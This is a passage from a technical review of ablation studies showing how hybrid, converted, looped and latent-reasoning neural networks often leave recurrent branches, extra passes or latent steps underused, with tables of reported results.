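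The hybrids lost less on short texts, perhaps because their attention layers can still look up individual tokens. Qwen3.5 is also seven times the size of the Gated DeltaNet model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of attention. The last row shows that a hybrid's recurrent state can still matter in long texts. When Wan and colleagues removed only half of OLMo Hybrid's state, accuracy on that test was 94.8%.

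### Low-rank heads that a model cannot lose

A head with a low effective rank may still be necessary. Sun and colleagues studied Qwen3-Next, another hybrid, and found that its linear attention heads form two groups of about equal size. The effective rank climbs to near its maximum in one group and stays low in the other. Each head stayed in the same group whether the text was prose, code or mathematics.

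Removing high-rank heads from the Instruct version lowered accuracy at finding a fact in a long text from 93.8% to 90.6%. Removing low-rank heads lowered it to 46.9%. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 68.8% without the high-rank heads and to 25.0% without the low-rank ones. All the scores are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each test had only 32 questions. The drop in retrieval from 93.8% to 90.6% would then be a single question, but the drop to 46.9% is too large to be chance. The high-rank heads are not redundant in the version trained to reason at length, where removing them cut retrieval from 90.6% to 62.5%.

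Sun and colleagues suggest that high-rank heads store everything until the contents interfere, while low-rank heads store selectively. This seems to conflict with the Mamba-2 result, where the layers that mattered for recall had the most even singular values. Part of the conflict may be explained by how "high-rank" is defined. With a threshold of one ten-thousandth, a head that is mostly a running mean can still count as high-rank, as in the four-dimensional example above. Some of the expendable high-rank heads in Qwen3-Next may therefore resemble the near-empty states in Mamba-2, but nobody has yet applied both measures to the same heads.

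### Attention alongside recurrence

A recurrent memory may also go unused because attention does the same job. In *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied an older kind of network in which one recurrent part reads a sequence, another writes the translation, and attention connects the two. They split each hidden state into an average for its position in the sequence, an average for the current word, and a remainder.

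In the simplest task, the networks had to convert letters to their numbers in the alphabet, so B, A, C became 2, 1, 3. The hidden states held almost nothing about earlier letters, since little remained after subtracting the average effects of the current letter and its position in the sequence. Recurrence supplied only the position, which attention needed to find the matching letter. Aitken and colleagues then cut the recurrent connections and added position information to the inputs, and the new network learned essentially the same solution. In networks without attention, the recurrent states had to carry all the information about the input sequence.

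Recurrence played a larger role in a task that turns commands such as "run twice" into outputs such as "RUN RUN". The recurrent network's hidden state at "twice" depended on the verb before it, so the network was using its memory for context. A network without recurrence instead attended to the word before "twice". Both kinds of network got at least 98% of the output words right, so the task could be solved without recurrence.

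### Transformers converted to use a recurrent branch

Training a large linear-attention model from scratch is expensive, so some developers convert a finished transformer. To do this, they replace the exponential $\exp(q \cdot k)$ in softmax with a product $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a small learned function. Since $\phi(q)$ is the same for every earlier token, it can move outside the sum:

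$$\sum_j \big(\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k_j)\big)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j\, \phi(k_j)^\top\Big)\, \phi(q).$$

The bracketed term on the right is a state of fixed size. A second running sum rescales the result so that the weights add up to 1. Brief further training then adjusts the model to the change.

Many conversions keep some softmax attention in a sliding window, so that each token can still attend directly to the most recent ones. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, examined a leading method of this kind, LoLCATs. In their version the window covers 64 tokens, the linear branch handles everything older, and the layer outputs

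$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{window} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{linear}.$$

They converted two models, switched off one branch or both, and tested the models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They also tested the converted Llama 3.1 model released with LoLCATs. The table gives average scores in percent. Guessing would score about 33.

| Active attention | Mistral-7B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
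| Original transformer | 68.26 | 71.32 | 73.01 |
| Window and linear branch | 65.48 | 67.55 | 71.08 |
| Window only | 65.56 | 66.08 | 71.45 |
| Linear branch only | 34.78 | 33.55 | 33.96 |
| None | 34.40 | 34.17 | 33.93 |

In Mistral-7B, removing the linear branch changed the average score by less than a tenth of a point, and using the linear branch alone was hardly better than using no attention. If the branch were merely redundant, the model should have kept much of its score when window attention was turned off. Anyone who looked only at the second row would have credited linear attention with recovering 96% of the original performance.

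The linear branch did contribute something in Llama 3. Without it, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a description, fell from 71.6% to 65.1%. The other five scores changed by less than two points each.

### Why equal weights did not produce equal use

The layer multiplies each branch's output by a fixed weight of one half, but this doesn't ensure that both outputs contain useful information. Suppose the linear branch outputs zero and the window branch outputs 10. The layer then outputs 5, and training can double the matrix applied to that output to make up for the halving. All the information comes from the window branch, even though the two weights are equal.

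Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the failure to the first stage of the conversion, which trains $\phi$ to imitate the original attention. They compared three training objectives on Mistral-7B and tested the linear branch alone, before any further fine-tuning:

| What training compares with the original attention | Score of the linear branch alone |
|---|---|
| The linear branch's attention weights | 46.94 |
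| The linear branch's output | 47.23 |
| The combined output of both branches | 35.41 |

LoLCATs uses the third objective, which measures error only in the combined output, so the linear branch doesn't have to work by itself. In the half-and-half version, the objective may give that branch an impossible target. If $F$ is the original attention's output and $W$ the window's, the error is zero when the linear branch outputs $2F - W$. Where recent tokens get nearly all the attention, $F$ and $W$ are almost equal, so this target is roughly $W$. But the linear branch handles only older tokens and cannot compute $W$ from them.

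The objective is only part of the explanation. In the two Llama models, the linear branch scored at most 38.2% with any of the three objectives, so these models may be harder to convert for other reasons. Fine-tuning can also make a model rely on the window again, which Benfeghoul and colleagues attribute to softmax attention being more expressive than linear attention.

### Why short tests hid the problem

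If a question fits within 64 tokens, the window covers all of it and the linear branch adds nothing. WinoGrande questions are one or two sentences long, and in most of the later experiments, WinoGrande scores were identical to two decimal places with and without the linear branch.

Information can also travel through the windows of successive layers. Each layer can carry it about 64 tokens further, so 32 layers could in principle carry it about 2,000 tokens without the linear branch. A moderately long question is therefore a weak test of whether the recurrent memory works.

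After conversion, Llama 3 showed a large loss on one of the six tests, falling from 63.9% to 48.8% on MMLU, but its average across all six was still 95% of the original model's.

### Dropping the window during training

Benfeghoul and colleagues tried three remedies. The simplest was to train the linear branch alone and add the window only at inference. The second was to train the linear branch alone, then briefly fine-tune both branches. The third, scheduled sliding-window dropout, was to switch the window off at random during fine-tuning. While the window is off, only the linear branch can bring in information from earlier tokens, so training has to improve that branch to reduce the error. In the best schedule for Mistral-7B, the window was off 90% of the time in the first pass through the data, 75% in the second and 50% after that.

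| Conversion of Mistral-7B | Both branches | Window only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-output objective | 65.48 | 65.56 | −0.08 |
| Window added after training | 66.02 | 61.66 | 4.36 |
| Linear branch first, then one pass with both | 65.85 | 65.09 | 0.76 |
| Window dropout, one pass | 66.15 | 62.39 | 3.76 |
| Window dropout, five passes | 66.30 | 64.04 | 2.26 |

With dropout, removing the linear branch substantially lowers scores. After one pass, the HellaSwag score falls from 71.6% to 53.8%, which accounts for about four fifths of the difference. The difference shrinks with further training, as the schedule leaves the window on more often.

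The score with both branches rose by less than a point in every case. The difference grew mostly because the window did worse alone, which shows that the model now depends on both branches but not that it performs much better. A working recurrent memory should help most on long documents, which none of these six tests uses.

### Hybrids trained from scratch

Models that have both recurrence and attention from the start of training seem to use both. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested two small hybrids in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. One of them, Falcon-H1-0.5B, runs a Mamba-2 branch and an attention branch side by side in each of its 36 blocks. Zeroing all the attention branches raised perplexity from 5.6 to 17.7, and zeroing all the Mamba-2 branches raised it to 295. Either change reduced MMLU accuracy from 57% to about 23%, no better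 than guessing.

These figures probably exaggerate the importance of the Mamba-2 branch's memory. If its states are mostly running means, as in the pure Mamba-2 models, then zeroing the branch also removes a nearly constant signal. Zeroing the branch only in the first third of the blocks reduced MMLU accuracy to 26%, compared with 54% when it was zeroed only in the last third.

The other model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 18 linear attention layers and 6 ordinary attention layers. Skipping the linear layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to about 268,000, and skipping the ordinary ones raised it to 625. But skipping a layer also removes its neurons, and Borobia and colleagues found that skipping 18 random layers raised perplexity even more, to about 1.7 million on average. Skipping six random layers raised it to about 41,000 on average, almost entirely because of one trial that included the first layer.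 The other trials averaged 350, compared with 625 for the ordinary attention layers. This suggests that the ordinary attention layers matter somewhat more than typical layers, even though the raw figures make the linear ones look far more important.

Retraining without a branch can reverse the imbalance found in the converted models. In *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, Koutsiaris (2026) trained small hybrids and versions with only one branch. The recurrent-only version reached a perplexity of 239, about the same as the full hybrids (231 and 240), while the attention-only version reached 315. These results come from one run each, the models differ in size, and the high perplexities mean all of them were still poor at predicting text. Attention might become more useful with further training.

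A recurrent memory can still be neglected when a model is trained from scratch. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) describes hybrids that combine sliding-window attention with layers of xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM. Larger windows made these models worse on long texts. With a short window, a model has to use its recurrent memory to retrieve anything further back, so training develops that memory more. Results on both short and long texts improved when the window size varied at random during training, between 128 and 2,048 tokens in one model with 1.4 billion weights.

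## Repeated passes and hidden reasoning steps that change little

Recurrence can give a model more computation before it answers, as well as memory. Looped models use it for this, as do models with latent reasoning steps, which feed their internal vectors back in as input before they write anything. In both designs, each step can't start until the previous one finishes, so an extra step takes more time even if it doesn't change the answer.

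### How much a repeated pass is worth

Most looped language models have three parts. A few layers at the start, the prelude, run once and turn the tokens into vectors. The block in the middle runs $r$ times. A few final layers, the coda, then turn the result into a prediction. Before each pass, many of these models also mix the prelude's output $e$ back into the running state, a step called input injection, so the rule for one pass becomes

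$$h_{k+1} = F_\theta(h_k, e).$$

To find out how a block run $r$ times compares with $r$ different blocks, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models. Each model applied 20 layers to every token: two in the prelude, two in the coda and 16 in the middle. The ordinary models had 16 different middle layers. The looped ones had 8 layers run twice, 4 run four times or 2 run eight times. At the same width, all of them did about the same amount of computation per token, but the looped models had fewer weights. One formula fitted all the losses:

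$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of weights outside the loop, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number inside it, and $D$ is the amount of training text. If the exponent $\varphi$ were 1, every pass would help as much as a new block, and if it were 0, passes after the first would add nothing. The best fit was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

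A block run four times therefore counts as $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ blocks, and a block run eight times as about 2.6. A looped model with 410 million weights might have about 200 million outside the loop and 210 million that run four times. Its loss should match that of an ordinary model with roughly $200 + 1.9 \times 210 \approx 600$ million weights, but training it takes as much compute as training one with $200 + 4 \times 210 = 1{,}040$ million. Schwethelm and colleagues report that such a model performs like an ordinary one with 580 million weights and takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

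The exponent depends on how people build and train the loop. Many developers save compute by calculating gradients through only the last few passes. At a fixed compute budget, this lowered the loss because the saved compute allowed training on more text. But it also lowered the exponent from 0.45 to 0.38, making four passes worth 1.7 blocks. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel residual streams from one pass to the next, raised the exponent to 0.65, making four passes worth 2.5 blocks.

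All these figures measure how well a model predicts ordinary text. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths word problems and reasoning exercises, whereas the looped models described earlier beat a deeper ordinary one on such exercises. The exponent also gives only the combined value of all the passes. Four passes could be worth 1.9 blocks because each repeat adds a little, or because the second pass adds almost a full block and the last two add nothing.

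### Passes that return what they were given

If another pass gives back the same vectors, the model has reached a fixed point:

$$h^* = F_\theta(h^*, e).$$

Suppose the state is a single number and each pass computes $h_{k+1} = 0.5\,h_k + e$, where $e$ comes from the input. If $e = 3$ and the state starts at 0, it goes to 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.63 and on towards 6. The tenth pass changes it by only 0.006. The state always settles at $2e$, so it still depends on the input. If the factor were 1 instead of 0.5, the state would grow by 3 on every pass and never settle.

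In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points in four models, using 256 school mathematics problems. They ran each model for 128 passes and measured how far the state after each earlier pass was from the final state. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted into a looped model all settled quickly. The fourth model, Ouro, which has no input injection, kept drifting. In tests on untrained networks of several designs, most settled with input injection, but none settled without it.

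After a loop has settled, its layers can still change the vector within each pass. Blayney and colleagues show that each layer in the block reaches its own fixed point, which can differ from those of the other layers. The first layer may move the vector from A to B and the second from B to C, until the last layer returns it to A. Every pass then repeats these steps with the same attention patterns. Dropping a whole pass from such a loop changes nothing, but removing one layer from the block could change a great deal. Layer-by-layer ablation would therefore suggest that the model makes heavy use of its layers, even though most of its passes were unnecessary.

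Different tokens need different numbers of passes to settle. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, counted a token in Huginn as settled once each further pass changed its vector by less than 2%. Later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position correlated only weakly (0.14) with the number of passes it needed. A fixed number of passes is therefore too many for some tokens and may be too few for others.

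A token on its second pass normally attends to the keys and values that earlier tokens produced on their second pass. Keeping only the keys and values from the final pass saves memory, and should do little harm if the earlier passes were converging on the same result. Huang and colleagues report that this barely changed Huginn's accuracy on school mathematics, but Ouro's accuracy collapsed when it ran four passes. So the keys and values from Ouro's final pass do not replace those from its intermediate passes.

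Training has a large effect here too. Huang and colleagues trained models with five passes and then ran them for 64. Perplexity rose by more than 25% when gradients had flowed through all five passes in training, but by at most 2% when they had flowed through only the last two. A similar shortcut lowered the exponent for Schwethelm and colleagues, so a training method that makes a loop settle may also make each pass less useful. The two groups cut off the gradients at different points, though, and a proper test would measure both effects in the same models.

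Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller network to predict the loop's final state directly from the prelude's output. This network replaced the loop while the model read the prompt, but the model still looped while writing its answer. The change made reading up to 1.79 times faster and lowered average scores by 1.0 to 4.5 points. A smaller network can therefore learn to predict much of what the loop computes from a prompt, once there is a trained loop to learn from.

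### Models that do gain from extra passes

Even when a loop eventually settles, the passes before that point can be essential. Le and colleagues report that Huginn, using the same weights throughout, scored 58.5% with 8 passes, 64.7% with 16 and 65.2% with 32 on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a likely continuation. The first doubling added about six points, and the second added half a point. This agrees with Blayney and colleagues' finding that the model's internal vectors became much more useful for answering questions over roughly the first ten passes and then stopped improving.

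They also tested a small looped model with more passes than it was trained on. They fixed by hand how much of the state carries over from one pass to the next, like the 0.5 in the example above. Training used 8 passes on average and never more than 16. With a carry-over of 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose beyond the training range. With 0.25, the state settled and perplexity stayed level up to 128 passes, so the extra passes did no harm but also brought no improvement.

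On some puzzles, extra passes keep helping for a very long time. In *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026) built a looped model with only 7 million weights that solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudokus and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. They designed it to avoid a fault they had seen in other looped models, in which later passes overwrite correct deductions and can even undo a finished solution. Such passes change a lot but make the answer worse, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its value.

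Some theory explains why extra passes can help at first and do harm later. For graph problems, *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) proves guarantees on how far a trained loop can go beyond its training depth. Each pass spreads information further across the graph, which makes larger problems solvable, but the same learned rule also sets a limit past which more passes do damage. In other tasks, a model fails if it settles. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) trains models to run a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that all update by a fixed rule. The state has to advance on every pass, so a model that reached a fixed point would be wrong from then on.

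Loops are harder to benefit from when they are added to a finished model. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) made Qwen3.5 models repeat about a quarter of their layers, which increased the computation per token by 25%. They compared each model with a copy trained without the loop on the same data for the same number of steps. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model with 0.8 billion weights scored 48.3% with the loop and 44.2% without it. The loop made no significant difference to the larger models, which scored 82.3% with it and 82.7% without it at 4 billion weights, and 85.9% and 86.5% at 9 billion.

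Even on a harder test set, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 59.7% both with and without the loop. The ordinary 9-billion model did better on that set, so there was room to improve. Too little training is a more likely explanation than easy tests. These models had at most about half a billion tokens in which to learn to use the loop, while Huginn trained on 800 billion and Ouro on 7.7 trillion. The results show that a large model does not make use of a loop after brief training, but they leave open whether it could learn to with more.

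### Refinement in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) became well known in 2025 for solving puzzles with only 27 million weights. Its developers tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. HRM contains two recurrent modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. An outer loop runs both modules repeatedly to revise the model's draft answer until a learned signal stops the process.

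HRM's developers credited its performance to the two-speed design. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, examined that claim in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on puzzles that are not public, compared with the 41% its developers had reported on public ones. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's, although nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may account for some of the gap.

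The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one round to two, which adds the first refinement, raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. This experiment changed the number of rounds in training, so it could not show whether the benefit came from refining answers at test time or from training with refinement. ARC Prize therefore took a model trained with up to 16 rounds and ran it for only one. It scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one round, although neither refined its answers. Running more rounds at test time added less than that.

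HRM's refinement loop largely helps with training, like the rotations that mark word order in transformers. Removing the loop from a trained HRM would understate its contribution, because most of that contribution is already in the weights.

When HRM runs for many rounds, it can settle on a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that one puzzle can have several fixed points, some of them false solutions, and that HRM stays at the first it reaches, usually the one nearest its starting state. The hidden states of models of this kind settle at different speeds depending on the puzzle. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026), the change in the hidden state dropped sharply after the first step on mazes, faded over several steps on Sudoku, and had no clear cut-off on ARC-AGI.

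A simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network of 7 million weights. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025, *Less is More*). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes the network as alternately updating a hidden state and a draft answer.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, read out the draft after each step in a published copy of this model, on 400 puzzles:

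| Steps | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.25% |
| 2 | 40.38% |
| 3 | 40.13% |
| 4 (as in training) | 40.50% |
| 6 | 40.50% |

The last three training steps together added about nine puzzles out of 400. Other parts of the system contributed more. The standard procedure runs the model on 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with the colours swapped or the grid turned, and takes a vote on the answer. Without the vote, accuracy fell from 40.00% to 29.25%. The model also receives a code that identifies the puzzle, and with a blank or wrong code it solved none.

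Roye-Azar and colleagues applied the vote at every depth in the table, so the vote may have hidden larger gains within single runs. They studied only one copy of the model, trained with four steps, while the strongest original version used six. They also did not retrain it with one step, and given what happened with HRM, a model trained that way might do much worse than 38%.

### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

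Language models often do better on hard problems if they write out their reasoning first. To write each word, a model computes a vector, turns it into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, and picks a word. Only that word becomes the next input, and the rest of the information in the vector is discarded. If the model picks "left" at 50% when "right" had 45%, the next input doesn't include the fact that "right" was almost as likely.

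Coconut, a method from 2024, skips the choice of a word. It feeds the vector itself back in as the next input. Aswal and colleagues write this as

$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x),\, e_{1:t}\big), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

Here $E(x)$ is the question as a list of vectors, $e_{1:t}$ are the latent reasoning steps so far, $h_t$ is the new vector, and $g$ either passes $h_t$ on unchanged or applies a small learned function to it. After a fixed number of steps, often five or six, the model goes back to writing words. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it piece by piece with latent steps. A related method, CODI, also trains the model to match the internal vectors of a teacher that writes out its reasoning.

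A latent step might help because its vector contains an intermediate result. It might also help regardless of the vector's content, by giving the model another position at which to compute or by signaling that the answer comes next. *CALR* (2026) separates these explanations with two kinds of tests. One replaces the content, either with the latent steps from another problem or with the same fixed steps for every problem. The other disturbs the channel by inserting random vectors of the usual length or by deleting the steps.

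### Replacing the steps with something else

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four language models to reason in words and, separately, in Coconut's latent steps. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then swapped the reasoning between questions, so that each model had to answer one question using the reasoning from another.

| Model | Accuracy with written reasoning, own → swapped | Accuracy with latent steps, own → swapped | Answers that changed, written | Answers that changed, latent |
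|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 52.8% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 62.3% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 74.9% | 23.1% |

The latent steps clearly mattered less than the written ones, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Written reasoning taken from another question may end by recommending option B, which is false information of the kind Li and Janson call spoofing, and two of the models dropped to the level of guessing. The latent steps also had some effect, since swapping them changed 18% of Llama 3's answers, though its accuracy stayed the same.

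The choice of test matters even more. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on artificial logic puzzles, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so the latent steps were never trained to help with such questions.

Disturbing the latent steps does more harm on school mathematics. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) added random noise to the last latent step before the answer, and the accuracy of a Llama model trained with Coconut fell from about 34% to about 20%. The same noise in the last word of written reasoning brought accuracy almost to zero. The paper interprets the remaining 20% accuracy as a sign of shortcuts, where the model reaches the answer straight from the question. Shortcuts were most pronounced in methods that give the latent steps little direct guidance in training.

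A chess model shows how much the verdict can depend on the replacement. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained a model with 14 billion weights to reason in latent steps about a position and then name a move. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Kshirsagar put the model through the same tests before and after that last stage:

- One fixed vector for every position on the board, or noise of the usual size, made no detectable difference.
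- Deleting the steps cost a little.
- Setting them to exactly zero reduced the share of legal moves to 1% before reinforcement learning and 9% after it.

The model needed vectors of a normal size in those positions, but their contents did not matter, so a test using only zeros would have wrongly suggested that it could not play without its latent reasoning. LLaMA2-7B similarly needs its massive activations but not their variation. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning mainly improved the weights during training, which would make it another case like HRM's refinement loop. The evidence for this is indirect, however, because the experiment did not include a model trained the same way without the latent steps.

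### Arithmetic, where the steps matter

Aswal and colleagues' deletion test hurt Coconut's arithmetic but not its search for paths through a graph. They also ran the test on several other models, all small and trained separately for each task. One of these had the same number of extra positions as Coconut but received fixed, learned vectors there instead of its own output.

| Model | Graph paths, with steps → without | Arithmetic, with steps → without |
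|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| Fixed vectors, no feedback | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |

Deleting the feedback from Coconut lowered its arithmetic score by 28 points, but a model trained without feedback scored only 9 points below the intact Coconut. The 9-point gap is a better estimate of what feedback adds to the design, because the 28-point drop reflects how much this trained model had come to depend on it.

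In the second row, arithmetic improved when the latent steps were removed. That model's training had jumped between stages, so it had kept training with fewer latent steps and more written reasoning. It may have gone back to writing out its reasoning, which works better for a model of this size.

Aswal and colleagues then ran the models on one question and pasted in vectors from a run on another. On the graph task, pasting in the question's vectors moved the output towards the other question's answer, but pasting in the latent steps had no effect, so the information was going directly from the question to the answer. Each latent step was almost a copy of the one before. On arithmetic, the latent steps changed from one to the next, and pasting in all of them together had the strongest effect for Coconut and CODI.

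Even on the graph task, the steps were still connected to the output. When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the few directions to which the loss was most sensitive, the answers began to change, and they changed more often than when random directions were amplified. They conclude that the use of latent steps is a matter of degree.

Some hidden reasoning steps matter more than others. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one of six steps to zero at a time in Coconut and CODI models and counted how many answers changed. On school mathematics, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers or more, and in several cases a middle step had the largest effect. On commonsense questions, models mostly changed fewer than 10% of their answers. Larger models changed fewer answers on both kinds of question.

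Since these were zeros, part of the effect may come from disruption rather than lost information, as in the chess model. Another of their experiments avoids that problem by stopping the latent reasoning early and having the model answer at once. The share of common-sense questions that models could solve levelled off after the first few steps, while the share of mathematics questions often kept rising, in some models up to the sixth and last step.

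### Hidden steps for reasoning about pictures

In several systems, the latent steps are meant to represent a picture that would help answer a question about an image. The model receives the image and the question, produces a short sequence of vectors, and then answers. In training, the target for those vectors usually comes from a real picture, most often an enlarged part of the original image.

In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four visual reasoning systems that use latent steps (LVR, LanteRn, Monet and ILVR). They either skipped the latent steps or replaced them with zeros, noise or steps made from an unrelated image. On two sets of visual questions, every system kept its accuracy to within 2 points under at least one of these replacements. Some did better, such as LVR, which got 68% right on one of the sets with its own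 steps and 76% with zeros.

If even one replacement leaves a system's accuracy unchanged, the system can reach that accuracy without the content of the steps. Other replacements did lower accuracy. On a third set, replacing the content with zeros cut one version of Monet from 76% to 41%, but the same version scored 78% with the steps skipped, so the zeros themselves must have caused the drop. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) reports the same pattern. Giving Monet one identical vector at every position for every image hardly changed its answers. The only large decline came from values close to zero, which made one version repeat itself.

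Latent steps can still improve these systems. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) examines a system whose latent steps raise its accuracy. It traces most of the gain to the markers before and after the steps, the answer format, and changes in where the model attends, and little to the vectors between the markers.

### When the steps hold something the model cannot get elsewhere

An enlarged part of an image contains no information that the full image lacks. Viveiros and colleagues suspected that this was why training had not taught the systems to use their latent steps, so they tested the idea by training LanteRn on three kinds of data. The first was the normal images. The second was images with the relevant part blacked out, so that only the latent steps contained it. The third was puzzles with Tetris-like shapes, in which the model is shown one shape before and after a rotation and has to apply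 the same rotation to another shape. The helper picture in these puzzles showed the rotation.

In the table, "correct steps" are vectors made from the real helper picture, and the last row shows results for a separate model trained with empty placeholders.

| Latent steps | Normal images | Key region blacked out | Rotated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 79% | 75% | 86% |
| Steps from an unrelated picture | 78% | 61% | 30% |
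| Noise | 79% | 59% | 26% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% | 25% |
| Trained with placeholders | 79% | 59% | 34% |

Viveiros and colleagues used the same architecture in all three columns. With normal images, what they put into the latent steps made no difference. In the other two columns it made a large difference, and on the rotated shapes every wrong replacement left the model near the 25% it would get by guessing.

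This also fits the results for text. A sum with several stages has intermediate results that aren't in the question, while a common-sense question often has none. The graph task fits less obviously, since a path also has intermediate points, but the small models could evidently find the answer in the question without help from the latent steps.

Training can also block the route that lets a model bypass its added components. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) gave a model 16 extra latent tokens and trained it normally. It scored 79.51% both with and without them. Another model, first trained with access to the image only through the latent tokens, scored 83.61% when it could see the image directly. When the image was again visible only through those tokens, the second model scored 70.49%, while the normally trained model dropped to 43.44%, the level expected from guessing. Window dropout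 served the same purpose in the converted transformers.

A model can rely on its latent steps and still produce poor ones. LanteRn scored 86% on rotated shapes when Viveiros and colleagues supplied the correct steps. When it had to produce its own, it scored 33%, about the same as the model with placeholders. Its vectors were nearly identical across puzzles, with an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Ablating those steps would barely lower its score, although this model, unlike the four original systems, would have used better ones.

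## Why training settles on a few of the available mechanisms

Some causes of idle parts belong to one mechanism, such as the growth of the residual stream or the saturation of gates. But parts also go unused in networks that have neither problem, and researchers have proposed at least five more general explanations:

- The data do not demand more.
- Parts compete for the error signal.
- Training from small weights favours simple solutions.
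- Random noise in training pulls neurons towards zero or towards each other.
- Spare parts help training even if the finished network does not need them.

All five could be true at once, but they predict different things about when idle parts appear and what would bring them into use.

### Tasks that need little

If a few parts can solve a task, the others may have nothing to add. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, express this in terms of compression. Imagine sending someone the labels of $n$ examples by first describing a rule and then listing corrections wherever the rule falls short:

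$$\text{total length} = \text{length of the rule} + n \times \text{corrections per example}.$$

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 bits per example to correct its errors, while a more complex rule takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1 bits per example. The shortcut gives the shorter total message up to 4,500 examples, and the complex rule does after that. Marty and colleagues predict that networks likewise switch from simple to complex features as the data grow. On partly artificial data, their networks went through the same sequence of solutions as an ideal compressor. So the solution a network settles on depends on the amount of data as well as the kind of task.

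Changing the task changes which parts of their architecture networks use. The highway network for object pictures used more of its layers than the one for handwritten digits, and LanteRn came to rely on its latent steps when the images lacked the information it needed. In *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026) found that simple decision tasks either did not require recurrence or became trivial for all but small networks. On eight harder tasks involving working memory, timing and producing sequences, randomly deleting even a small share of the recurrent connections brought performance close to chance.

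Those networks still had spare connections. Senthil and Chaudhuri removed 60% of all the connections and strengthened the rest, choosing which to keep by their strength and by the activity of the neurons they join. The networks performed well above chance without retraining.

A network can use more parts than its task needs. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained networks with two hidden layers on a logical function with 4 inputs and 16 outputs. Three neurons in the first hidden layer and two in the second are enough for this function. To estimate how many neurons a trained network used, they multiplied the weights along every path to the outputs and counted the neurons that accounted for 90% of the total. In both layers, the count was close to the full width, and it rose when they made the layers wider.

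Large weights do not prove that a neuron is necessary, and some of these neurons may be near-copies that could be merged. Still, the result shows that standard training can spread a small task over almost everything available. Parts of a network can stay idle because the task doesn't need them, but something else must determine whether they do.

### Competition for the error signal

Gradient descent changes a weight only if the change would reduce the error, so once one part of a network has removed the error, the other parts stop learning.

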